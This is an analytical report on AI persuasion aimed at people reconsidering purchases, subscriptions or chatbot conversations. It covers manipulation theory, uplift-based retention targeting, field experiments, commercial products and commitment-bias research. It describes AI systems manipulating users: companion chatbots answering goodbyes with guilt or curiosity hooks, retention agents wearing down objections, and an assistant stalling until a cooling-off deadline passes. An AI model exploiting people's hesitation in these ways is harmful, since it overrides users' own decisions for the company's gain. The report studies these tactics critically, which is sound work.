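# Regulating AI persuasion aimed at people who are having second thoughts

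## Persuading people who are reconsidering a decision

Companies have always tried to win back hesitant customers, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to do it. Software can detect that a shopper has left a website with a full basket, that a subscriber has opened the cancellation page or that a user has typed "goodbye" to a chatbot, and it can message that person within seconds. People in this position are having second thoughts, meaning that they are reconsidering a decision they have made or nearly made. Re-engagement is any attempt to bring them back to the purchase, contract, service or conversation. Legislators have dealt with re-engagement by humans for decades, in rules on doorstep sales, timeshares and subscriptions. Automated re-engagement raises the same question of when a company is helping a hesitant person decide and when it is taking advantage of the hesitation.

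In a hypothetical case, a woman signs a contract at her front door on Monday evening for a 6,000-dollar home battery. On Wednesday she asks the AI assistant on the seller's website how to cancel. The assistant could tell her which form to fill in, where to send it and by what date. If her brother has warned her that wiring the battery in will cost another 1,500 dollars, it could tell her that the contract already includes that work. Or it could say that cancelling would waste the evening she spent with the salesperson and the effort she has since put into clearing a wall in the garage.

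Only the first reply answers her question. The second gives her a reason she can check against the contract, and she may be glad of it if she was worried about the wiring. The third doesn't mention the battery. The evening she spent is gone whether she keeps the contract or cancels it, so appealing to it gives her no reason to prefer either. When this appeal works, it works through commitment bias, the tendency to stay with a choice because one has already made, announced or paid for it.

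### Four moments of hesitation

A company learns least from an unfinished purchase. Baymard Institute's *Cart Abandonment Rate*, a collection of studies on online shopping, has put the share of abandoned baskets at around 70% for over a decade. In the institute's own survey, 42% of US online shoppers had left a basket because they were just browsing or not ready to buy. With that group excluded, extra costs stood at 40% among the remaining reasons. Some shoppers also use the basket to compare prices or keep a list for later. An abandoned basket may therefore mean that the shopper found the purchase too expensive, plans to buy later, or had no real intention of buying.

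A person who has signed a contract but can still withdraw has agreed only provisionally. In many places, the law gives doorstep buyers a cooling-off period, a few days to withdraw without giving a reason. The battery buyer wanted the battery when she signed on Monday with a salesperson in the hall, and her question on Wednesday shows that something has changed, though not what. Time matters more here than at the other moments, because if the assistant keeps her talking past the deadline, she owes 6,000 dollars.

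A subscriber who asks to cancel has usually tried the service, and must act to stop paying. The *Negative Option Rule* (2024), from the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explains that such subscriptions rely on a "negative option", a term that lets the seller treat a customer's silence as acceptance. Many companies respond to a cancellation request with a save offer, or "save", which may be a discount, a pause or an argument for staying. The definition of a save is disputed. The FTC's draft definition covered extra offers, changes to the agreement, reasons to stay and "similar information". *Comments to the FTC on the Negative Option Rule* (2023), from the think tank the Center for Data Innovation, asked the agency to limit the definition to offers and benefits, and to exempt certain information. Correcting a subscriber's mistake about what her plan includes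 would count as a save under the FTC's draft, but probably not under the think tank's wording.

A user's goodbye is a newer signal, seen mostly in conversations with companion chatbots, which companies market as a friend, partner or confidant. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of chatbot conversations for 60 common parting phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of those with a wellness companion called Flourish, and in 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Most users therefore left without saying goodbye, but the share who said it rose with the number of messages and passed 50% in the most engaged conversations.

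### Silence, doubt and a stated decision

When a shopper closes the tab without saying why, the company can't tell whether she forgot, lost her connection, found the item cheaper elsewhere or decided against it. Sellers also interpret silence in whichever way suits them. They treat a subscriber's silence in the month of renewal as agreement to pay, but a shopper's silence as a sign that she hasn't finished yet.

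When a person voices doubt, she shows the company that she is still deciding. If she asks "Does the price include wiring?", the company can answer without intruding, even if the answer favours buying. Once she writes "Please cancel my contract", she has decided and wants the company to carry out her decision. She may still be wrong about a fact, but a company that keeps arguing is now trying to change her decision rather than helping her make it.

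The battery buyer's question falls somewhere between the two. Some people who ask how to cancel have already decided, and others want to know that they can cancel before they think further. Giving her the steps helps in either case. A user who says goodbye to a chatbot does state a decision, but it is a small one to stop talking tonight, and they may have no thought of giving up the app.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

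Here, "persuasion" means rational persuasion, though some researchers use the word for any attempt to change a belief or an action. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define rational persuasion as offering people reasons that they can think about and evaluate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. The wiring reply passes this test because its argument would fail if the buyer read the contract and found no wiring in it.

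Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what someone does. Kiener's *Coercion* describes a threat as a proposal to make a person worse off if she does not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make her better off. Whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer therefore depends on what it is compared with. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article set the terms of the debate, distinguished what would normally happen from what morally ought to happen. An ordinary save offer, such as half price for a customer who is trying to cancel, is an offer on either comparison because she can still leave freely. But suppose a company routinely delays cancellation requests for weeks, and tells a customer it will process hers today if she first listens to a pitch. This is an offer compared with the company's usual conduct, but a threat compared with what it owes her. Nozick's account classes it as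 a threat because she would prefer the company to do what it owes. A discount can thus be harmless or part of coercion, depending on how hard the company has made it to refuse.

Manipulation falls between these two, though its boundaries are disputed. Susser and colleagues, who give the leading account of online manipulation, define it as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. "Covertly" means that people are unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. The appeal to the battery buyer's lost evening might qualify, because she can understand the sentence without noticing why it moves her.

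In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden. He borrows the case of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. This can work even if Janice knows exactly what her father is doing. Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons they may have for doing so.

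Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. On that view, a car salesperson who plays on a buyer's pride has manipulated him only if the buyer fails to see through it. Whether manipulation occurred then becomes a matter of luck, and governments are tempted to educate buyers when they ought to restrain sellers. This criticism is a little hasty, because Susser and colleagues also call attempted covertness central, and treat the victim's awareness as relevant only to whether the attempt succeeded. Open guilt trips are a harder problem for them. They suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment, but this does not fit the case of Janice's father very well.

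The choice between the accounts has practical consequences for AI systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an algorithm that tries out different messages and keeps whichever raises purchases or engagement. The algorithm may settle on messages that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, although nobody intended that result. It is hard to classify such messages as manipulative on an account that requires intention. It is easier on Klenk's account, which defines manipulation by what the influencer took care over, because a company that trains its assistant only to keep customers under contract has taken no care over whether they see their reasons. Klenk's definition also covers much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this because manipulation, on that view, is not always wrong, so a regulator who adopted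 the definition would still have to say which careless influence to forbid.

Legislators may be able to work with a rougher definition. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) suggests treating manipulation as influence that does not respect a person's capacity for "reflective and deliberative choice", but acknowledges that no single definition exists. Designers and regulators also use a more concrete term, "dark pattern", for a design that steers users into choices they would not make if they saw the options plainly. One example is an opt-out button labelled "No, I like paying full price". Another is an app that lets people sign up on a phone but requires a desktop computer to delete the account.

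De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They had a language model play a user who chatted briefly with an app and then said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases, the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as inducing guilt ("You're leaving already?") or curiosity, for example about a selfie the user hadn't seen yet. Unlike a hidden cancel button, these replies don't obstruct the user, who can leave by not typing anything more.

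### Why the same message can help and harm

Suppose that on Thursday the battery company writes: "Your order is still open. You can confirm or cancel until Friday." The message reminds one buyer to send the cancellation form she had forgotten, which saves her 6,000 dollars. Another buyer cancelled by telephone on Wednesday, and this is the fourth such message she has received. She starts to wonder whether her call counted, and by the fifth she may find it easier to let the installers come. Both women received the same text, which even mentions cancelling. Their cases differ in what each had already decided and how many messages came before, neither of which appears on the screen.

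A ban on manipulation would not fully solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide alone and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This seems to be too much influence, but not manipulation. A company could wear people down by sending them enough true and relevant statements. Limits on the number and timing of messages do not depend on how manipulation is defined, which is one reason to consider them alongside rules on content.

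The content of a persuasive message is hard to judge. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) concedes that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation matters in theory but is hard to sustain in practice, because many conversations contain both. A fitness coach can cite proven health benefits and then make the client ashamed of last week. Facts can also mislead through selection. If the assistant mentions the wiring but not that the battery is too small to run the buyer's heating, she is worse informed than she thinks, even though everything it told her is true.

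### The case for re-engagement and the case against it

People forget things they want to do. They leave a form half filled, or their bank card expires and a policy lapses. A reminder is a message that brings a fact or an open choice back to someone's attention without pressing them towards one answer. It takes a few seconds to read. People also misunderstand what they have bought, and the seller is often in the best position to notice. If a customer cancels because of a mistaken belief, for example about wiring, the company does little to respect her judgement by staying silent.

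CCIA (2023), a trade association for technology companies, told the FTC that customers who accept offers at cancellation can very often get reduced rates, additional products and free items. It gave no figures there, and its members have an obvious interest, but the claim is believable because a subscriber who thinks $15 a month is too much but $9 is fair benefits from hearing that $9 is available. The FTC itself accepts that subscriptions can bring lower prices and uninterrupted service, which customers lose if they cancel hastily.

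Second thoughts are not always wiser than first ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who helps her keep to her decision, even by somewhat manipulative means, seems to support her autonomy more than undermine it. A milder, commercial example is a smoker who pays for a course to help him quit, then has a bad evening and wants his money back.

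However, the company gains when the person stays, whether or not staying is good for her, so it has a strong incentive to correct mistakes that make people leave and little incentive to correct those that make them stay. The argument from price also has a weakness. A discount offered only to customers who try to leave shows that the company could have charged less all along, and those who don't try to leave keep paying the full rate. Customers may also have to work to get the discount. The law firm ZwillGen reads the FTC's commentary as suggesting that cancellation is neither simple nor easy when customers must get through upsells, unreasonable hoops or long waits.

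Second thoughts can also be better informed. On Monday the battery buyer heard one side, from a salesperson standing in her hall. By Wednesday she has slept, talked to her brother and perhaps looked up prices. If an assistant steers her back to Monday's answer, she loses the benefit of what she has learned since. Automation makes this more worrying because software can write to every hesitating customer at the hour when each is most likely to give in, while a salesperson can visit only so many homes in an evening. Susser and colleagues argue that digital surveillance continually exposes people's weaknesses and lets companies work out when and how to intervene.

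Re-engagement sometimes goes wrong, but how often is much less clear. The FTC receives tens of thousands of complaints a year about negative option practices. These cover hidden charges and unwanted enrolment as well as obstructed exits, and people do not write to a regulator about a reminder that helped them. Whether contacting someone risks more harm than leaving them alone also depends on the situation. A shopper who gets no reminder can usually go back to her basket, but someone who forgets to renew her home insurance may face a large uninsured loss. For the battery buyer, being persuaded to go ahead is the greater risk, because after Friday she can no longer change her mind for free.

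## How systems detect hesitation and choose whom to contact

The battery company could tell that the buyer was having second thoughts because she asked how to cancel. Most people who hesitate say nothing, so companies infer hesitation from their behaviour. Software then estimates how likely each person is to leave, chooses whom to contact and which message, channel and offer to use, and adjusts these choices based on the results.

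### Signals of hesitation

Some signals, such as an abandoned basket or a visit to the cancellation page, appear within seconds. Shop websites can also run a script that tracks the cursor and opens a window, often with a discount, when the cursor moves towards the button that closes the page. The script can't distinguish a shopper who is giving up from one who is switching to another tab.

A customer's use may decline over months without her noticing. Earlier studies found that customers whose use is falling are more likely to leave, but the decline can be a weak predictor. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, followed customers of a South American mobile operator. Among those the operator did not contact, 6.3% of customers with falling spending left within three months, compared with 6.6% of those with rising spending.

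Chat messages can be more revealing. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (Weisser and Lukassen, 2026) tested 25 systems on 317 labelled customer messages, some of which signalled an intention to leave ("churn" means losing customers). Sixteen were typed decision models, a new kind of AI model that answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text. The best six reached F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. F1 falls when a model misses people who are leaving or flags people who aren't. These six typically took 0.26 to 0.60 seconds per message and cost less than five cents per 1,000 messages, so a company could afford to check everything its customers type. Real conversations may be harder to classify, because crowd workers wrote the test messages in a game-like setting and some models may have seen them in training.

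The test counted a message as a sign of leaving if the customer intended to leave or was seriously considering it. This suits a company that wants to keep both kinds of customer, but it doesn't distinguish people who are still deciding from those who have decided. Questions did not count, so a system built on these rules might overlook the battery buyer when she asks how to cancel.

### From risk to uplift

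Companies often turn such signals into a risk score. *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away* (2007), a paper on mobile operators by the consultancy Stochastic Solutions, describes the method. The operator takes customer records from one half-year, such as the cost per minute and the share of calls that dropped, and checks which customers left in the next. It fits a statistical model that uses the records to predict who will leave, applies the model to its current customers and contacts those with the highest scores.

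The score estimates who will leave, but the company wants to know whom it could keep by contacting them. It therefore needs the uplift, the change in a person's probability of staying that contact causes:

uplift(x) = P(stay | contacted, x) − P(stay | not contacted, x)

Here x is everything the company knows about the person, and the vertical bar means "given". If customers with a particular x have a 95% chance of staying when left alone and a 97% chance when called, their uplift is 2 percentage points.

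A company can't observe what the same person would do both with and without a call, so it has to compare similar groups. If it calls only the customers it expects to lose, more of them may leave than of the others even if the calls help, which would make the calls look harmful. If it chooses whom to call at random, the groups differ only in the call and in random variation, so the difference in the share who stay estimates the call's effect. The company can then model how this effect varies with x. *Affordable Uplift* (2019) notes that companies often run randomised tests to judge whole campaigns, but less often use them to estimate effects on individuals.

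As an example, take three groups of 1,000 customers, in which each customer who stays is worth 100 dollars.

| Group | Stay if left alone | Stay if contacted | Uplift | Gain from contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 91% | +1 point | 1,000 dollars |
| B | 40% | 52% | +12 points | 12,000 dollars |
| C | 70% | 62% | −8 points | −8,000 dollars |

A company that ranks customers by risk contacts group B first, where 60% would leave, and then group C, where 30% would. Contacting C loses two thirds of what the company gained from B, leaving 4,000 dollars before the cost of contact. If the company ranks by uplift, it contacts B and then A, and earns 13,000 dollars before that cost. Group A is worth contacting only if each attempt costs less than a dollar.

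Suppose that of the 120 extra people who stay in B, 40 had forgotten to renew and needed a reminder. The other 80 are reversals, meaning that they had decided to leave and told the company so, but stayed after it contacted them. Some of these 80 may be glad they stayed, while others may have just given in. The uplift score is the same for all 120, and each brings in 100 dollars. The company can't identify the 120 individually, because it doesn't know which of the 520 people who stayed would have done so anyway.

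The company could add to the model's inputs whether a customer has said she is leaving. But if customers who had said so responded better to contact, the model would rank them higher, and they would get more calls.

### What the field experiments found

Real campaigns can backfire, as contact does in group C. Ascarza and colleagues' experiment covered 64,147 customers who would have paid less on at least one of two larger plans in each of the previous three months. The operator phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, to recommend these plans and did not contact the other 10,058. It offered those who switched 15 dollars of extra credit a month for three months. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the phoned group left, compared with 6.4% of the others.

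Ascarza and colleagues give two explanations. The call may have overcome customers' inertia, since even those who turned the offer down later switched plans more often than the control group (8.2% against 6.5%). It may also have drawn their attention to their past use of the service and what they were paying. The call raised departures by 4.6 percentage points among customers with falling spending and by 2.4 points among those with rising spending, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. In this experiment, falling spending predicted who would react badly to a call better than it predicted who would leave without one.

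Only 828 customers accepted the offer, and 5.9% of them left. People who accept an offer to upgrade may well have been planning to stay, so the company has to compare everyone it contacted with the control group. Comparing only those who accepted would have made the campaign look like a success.

The campaign hurt the operator but may have helped some of the customers who left. They had been overpaying, and a truthful call may have prompted them to compare other offers. The study had no data on whether they found a better deal. An operator that targets by uplift would learn not to call such customers, which would spare them a sales pitch but also keep useful information from them.

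Stochastic Solutions, a consultancy, reports that one mobile operator's campaign cut customer departures from 30% to 25%, while another's raised them from 9% to 10%. It calculated that the second operator could have reduced departures by one point by contacting only the 30% of customers an uplift model ranked highest. However, this calculation comes from a paper that promotes such modelling.

*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used two further field experiments to compare targeting customers by their risk of leaving with targeting them by their response to an offer. A North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal messages, and a Middle Eastern mobile operator texted some customers an offer of extra credit. The companies did not test the two targeting methods against each other, so Ascarza used the results to estimate which customers responded best and then simulated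 each method. Choosing customers by response instead of risk lowered simulated departures by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association, whose journal published the paper. In some cases, targeting the customers at highest risk increased departures.

A company may also care more about keeping some customers than others. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* proposes ranking customers by the profit that contacting them would bring, after counting the cost of contact and what they would go on to pay. In two field experiments, this was more profitable than competing methods. Under this rule, two people can have the same doubts, and contact can raise their chances of staying equally, yet the company may treat them differently because one pays more.

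### Choosing the message, channel and offer

*CARRE* (Kim and Park, 2026) describes a prototype that chooses an action for each customer from a fixed catalogue. The prototype predicts how much each action would lower the customer's risk of leaving, takes the cost into account, and uses a language model to explain the choice. The chosen actions lowered predicted risk by about 80% more than those of a simpler method. But Kim and Park tested the prototype on 313 records from an IBM dataset and did not contact any customers, so they don't know whether anyone would have stayed.

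Discounts can also create time pressure. *Response Transformation and Profit Decomposition for Revenue Uplift Modeling* (2019) uses data from an online marketing agency that targeted shop visitors in real time. The agency offered a discount to a randomly chosen three quarters of them, and 7.2% of the rest bought something without one. The discount was valid only for that browsing session, so unsure shoppers had little time to think it over.

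*The rules behind the retention offer* (Tsoury, 2026) reports that the FTC has proposed that businesses disclose personalised prices, and the basis for them, where customers would not expect prices to be personalised.

A language model can turn a reminder into a sales pitch. *CRMAgent* (2025) describes a system that rewrites merchants' marketing messages. In one example, a merchant had written a mild reminder to people who had abandoned their baskets. The system changed it to "Your cart is waiting—grab RM3 off now!" (RM is the Malaysian ringgit) and added a condition that encouraged shoppers to buy more. Another part of the system compared the original and rewritten messages and usually rated the rewritten ones better, but this comparison didn't measure what shoppers wanted.

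*Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) describes a trial with over a million people who had recently stopped opening the app for Mercari, an online marketplace. Half received emails with a standard title, and the other half received emails with titles written by a language model.

Other systems adjust their messages to each user's behaviour. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (Jeunen and Wheeler, 2025) compared such a system with ordinary rule-based messages in a two-month randomised trial on a financial app during tax season. The adaptive system cut unsubscribes by 21% and led more people to file early. Jeunen and Wheeler work for Aampe, a company that sells this kind of messaging. Unsubscribes may have fallen because people found the messages more useful, but a system that learns from unsubscribes could also learn to send as many messages as people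 will put up with.

### What language models change

With prewritten messages, a customer who objected got a reply only if an employee stepped in. A language model can write a new argument for each person and answer their objections. After it settles the battery buyer's question about the wiring, she may say she has seen a cheaper battery, and the model can then compare the warranties. Each answer may be true and useful, but the model can probably keep answering until she has no objections left.

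Companies can also train models to keep people in the conversation. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a sales agent called Javo, trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of the training used 190,000 pairs of sellers' replies from similar points in a conversation. It favoured the reply that was followed by progress towards a sale, such as a booking, over the one after which the customer stalled or left. Further examples taught the model not to invent discounts or product claims.

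Tannenbaum, who founded the company that sells Javo, tested it on 100 websites between May and September 2026. The test randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to a general-purpose AI model, to no agent or, on some sites, to human staff. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent, and returns and cancellations did not rise. In 60% of conversations with Javo, the customer raised an objection that the seller resolved, compared with 57% for human staff and 39% for the general-purpose model. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with human staff. The study had no independent statistical review.

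The difference in cost could change whom companies contact. Talking to all 1,000 customers in group A would keep ten more of them and bring in 1,000 dollars. At 3.40 dollars per conversation, that would cost 3,400 dollars, which gave a company good reason to leave them alone. At 6 cents per conversation, it would cost 60 dollars, so the company could now profit from contacting them all.

### Systems on the market

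In July 2025, Meta was testing chatbots that message users first. The tests, called Project Omni, aimed to bring users back and keep them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), which cites documents seen by Business Insider. One sample chatbot, "The Maestro of Movie Magic", offered recommendations for the user's next movie night. Meta confirmed to TechCrunch that it was testing follow-up messages, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*.

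According to The Decoder, a chatbot could write only to users who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and could send only one follow-up. These rules limit unwanted messages, but they also direct the messages at people who have already shown they like talking to the chatbot.

Vendors' pages show what companies can buy, but they are poor evidence of how well the products work. StateSet's *AI Commerce Agent* advertises one product that covers most of the pipeline. The page says that when a subscriber wants to cancel, the product identifies the reason and offers a discount, a delay or "product education". It also scores subscribers' risk of leaving, sends messages from approved templates and reports the uplift every morning.

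Sierra sells AI agents for customer service, including agents that handle cancellation requests for telecoms and media companies. Its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists "a saved cancellation" among the results that clients can pay for. Sierra usually charges nothing if the conversation doesn't resolve the matter. This pricing gives the vendor a direct interest in getting customers to stay, whatever their reasons for leaving. The vendor may also be paid for customers who would have changed their minds anyway, whom a measure of uplift would exclude.

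In July 2026, Sierra launched Horizon, whose agents call and text people over weeks or months for work such as refinancing loans and selling insurance, according to the investment research site Sacra. An agent like this could stay in touch with someone who bought from a door-to-door seller throughout the buyer's cooling-off period.

Some agents work for the customer instead. PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026) describes how Rowan, an agent from the personal finance company Rocket Money, texts customers when it finds a way to save them money and then acts on it. If an agent like Rowan handles a cancellation, the customer may never see the save offer, even one she would have liked.

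## Why people keep to a choice they have come to doubt

The battery company's appeal to the buyer's lost evening relies on commitment bias, a term that covers several effects psychologists study separately. In a review of this research, Isenberg and Brauer (2022) define consistency as acting in line with one's own earlier beliefs, statements and actions. A seller can exploit it by asking for something small first, or by changing the terms after the customer has agreed. Other effects require only the purchase itself. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

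### Small requests and changed terms

The foot-in-the-door technique begins with a request that almost anyone would agree to and follows it with a larger one. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance Without Pressure*, telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about household soaps. Three days later a caller asked them to let five or six men into the house for two hours to list everything in the cupboards. Of the 36 women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of another 36 who had not been called before.

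In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny safe-driving sign two weeks before. Nearly half of those who had signed a petition about keeping California beautiful also agreed. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as the kind of person who helps, which would explain why the petition worked although it had nothing to do with driving.

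Later results were weaker. Beaman and colleagues (1983), in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, pooled the experiments done by then and found a small average effect. Nearly half of the experiments showed no effect or the opposite effect.

An assistant could try the technique on the battery buyer by first asking what she liked about the battery, and then asking whether she would keep the installer's appointment "just in case". But the people in Palo Alto had no particular reason to refuse, whereas she has already asked how to cancel.

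In low-balling, a seller gets agreement on good terms and then makes them worse. Cialdini and colleagues (1978), in *Low-Ball Procedure for Producing Compliance*, phoned 63 students to invite them to an experiment that started at seven in the morning. When the caller mentioned the hour first, 31% agreed and 24% turned up. When the caller mentioned it only after they had said yes, 56% still agreed and 53% turned up. Both groups faced the same early start, so the difference came from when they were told about it.

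Burger and Caputo (2015) give the standard commercial example of low-balling. A customer and a salesperson agree on the price of a car, and the salesperson then claims to have discovered that it has to be 500 dollars higher. The customer may still buy the car because they feel committed to the purchase, feel obliged to the salesperson or don't want to look unreliable. Burger and Caputo think that several of these explanations are probably right. A hesitant battery buyer might agree to go ahead because the wiring is included, and only then hear about a site inspection fee. Low-balling depends on the seller holding something back, so a rule against hidden charges would catch many cases, and regulators wouldn't need a theory of commitment to apply it.

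### Money and effort already spent

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, define the sunk cost effect as a greater tendency to continue something after putting money, effort or time into it. They asked 61 students to imagine having bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 one to Wisconsin, and expecting to enjoy Wisconsin more. The trips were on the same weekend, and it was too late to return or sell either ticket. Just over half chose Michigan.

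In another question, students imagined they were president of an airline that had almost finished developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival brought out a better one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last million dollars to finish it. Among 60 students told that the airline had not yet started, only 10 would spend a million on the same idea. Students whose airline had almost finished the plane also rated its chances of success higher, at 41% compared with 34%. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether this greater optimism was a cause or a result of the decision to continue.

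People may carry on to avoid looking wasteful. Another possible explanation comes from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, in which each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. In an example adapted from the economist Richard Thaler, two friends have tickets to a football game on the night of a blizzard. One won his ticket and the other paid for his.

Suppose that losing x dollars hurts by √x, that the game is worth 4 on the same scale, and that sitting in the storm is as bad as losing 16 dollars. The friend with the free ticket gets 4 − √16 = 0 from going and 0 from staying at home, so he doesn't mind which he does. If the other friend paid 9 dollars, his sums are:

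going: 4 − √(9 + 16) = −1

staying: −√9 = −3

He goes, although the 9 dollars he spent on the ticket are lost either way. The storm causes his friend 4 units of pain, but it adds only 2 to the 3 he already feels. This happens only if he counts the ticket and the storm as one loss. If he had written off the ticket, the storm would cause him 4 units too. A message telling the battery buyer not to let Monday evening go to waste encourages her to combine her losses in the same way, even if she had stopped thinking about Monday.

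Arkes and Blumer also tested the effect with real money. They sold season tickets for a university theatre, randomly charging buyers the full price of 15 dollars or giving them a discount of 2 or 7 dollars. Over the first five plays, buyers who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the differences were not significant. This experiment is famous but rather weak. It had only 54 participants, and the differences over the first five plays are statistically significant only under a one-tailed test, which does not allow for an effect in the other direction. Oddly, a discount of 2 dollars also mattered as much as one of 7.

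A larger field test did not find the effect. *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, 2010) reports a door-to-door sale of a water purifier in Lusaka, Zambia, in which households got a surprise discount after they had agreed to buy. Those who ended up paying more did not use the purifier more. The effect does replicate in imagined choices. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) put a version of the football question to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Those who imagined having paid were keener to go, by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is a small difference.

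Knowing economic theory may not do much to reduce the sunk cost effect. Arkes and Blumer found the effect just as strong in students who had taken economics courses as in those who had not. *Sunk cost fallacy*, an entry on a behavioural economics website, cites later work by Ronayne and colleagues in which a capacity for reflection could reduce it. If having time to think makes buyers more reflective, that would favour giving them time.

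### Growing surer after choosing

People may also become more confident in a choice simply because they have made it. Knox and Inkster (1968), in *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time*, asked 141 people at a Vancouver racetrack to rate their horse's chances from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.5 among those about to bet two dollars and 4.8 among those who had just bet. Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, found the same pattern at the Canadian National Exhibition among visitors who were about to play games of chance or had just agreed to play them.

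The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that the psychologist Leon Festinger thought people feel when two of their beliefs conflict. *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Post-Transaction Communications in Reducing Cognitive Dissonance*, Hunt's 1968 doctoral thesis, gives the example of a woman who buys a Whirlpool washing machine but likes a feature found only on the General Electric one. On Festinger's theory, she can reduce the discomfort by changing one of the beliefs, adding others that support her choice, or deciding that the matter isn't important. The discomfort should be greater when the decision matters more and when the rejected option is more attractive.

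The laboratory evidence for the theory has been disputed. Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in Desirability of Alternatives*, had women rate the desirability of eight objects, choose one of two as a gift, and then rate the objects again. They tended to rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that this could happen even if nobody changed her mind. Ratings are imprecise, so a woman who gives a toaster and a radio the same score and then picks the toaster probably liked it a little more all along, and her second rating is likely to show it. Experiments designed to avoid this problem still find that choosing changes preferences, but only moderately.

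Hunt also reports an early criticism by Chapanis and Chapanis (1964), who judged dissonance theory "not proven". They found seven dissonance experiments in which the researchers had discarded between 10% and 82% of their subjects, often after seeing the data.

The largest recent test of dissonance theory concerned a different prediction, about induced-compliance experiments, in which researchers get people to argue against their own opinion. The theory predicts that people who feel they chose to do so will shift their opinion more than people who were told to. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis et al., 2024) reports a test of this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. The feeling of choice made no difference. Participants who argued against their own view did end up closer to the opposing one than those who wrote about something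 neutral, so the writing seems to have had some effect, but not for the reason the theory gives. The racetrack result may well be real and have another cause.

Large purchases don't always cause dissonance. The marketing scholar Jagdish Sheth discusses a study by Engel that found none in car buyers, and suggests that this was because more than 60% had bought the same brand before. A first-time battery buyer has no such experience. A seller who wanted to use her discomfort would tell her that she had made an excellent choice, as Hunt tried with refrigerator buyers.

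### Ownership and inaction

People often demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class and let them trade. Owners typically wanted about $5.25 for a mug, while buyers typically offered no more than $2.75. The researchers attribute this gap to people feeling the loss of something more strongly than its gain.

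People tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it. Plott and Zeiler (2005) made this gap disappear by training participants in the pricing procedure and keeping their answers anonymous, so part of it may come from confusion or habits of haggling. Sellers can still easily create a feeling of ownership. "We've reserved your battery" suggests to the buyer that she would be giving something up, even though the unit may still be one of hundreds in a warehouse.

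Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) asked people how they would invest an inheritance, and an option became more popular when the question said the money was already invested in it. People might keep to an existing choice because deciding takes effort, because they expect to regret a mistake more if it results from making a change, or because they assume the present arrangement exists for a good reason.

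This effect has the strongest support of any discussed here, from related work on defaults, the options that apply when people do nothing. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, pooled 58 tests and found an average effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, though it varied a great deal. If the battery buyer does nothing, she keeps the contract, so her seller may do better by saying nothing than by arguing. An assistant that offers to "look into it and get back to you" can use up her remaining days to cancel without arguing for the battery at all. Contact can also break inertia, as it did when the South American mobile operator's calls prompted customers to leave.

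### What happened when sellers contacted recent buyers

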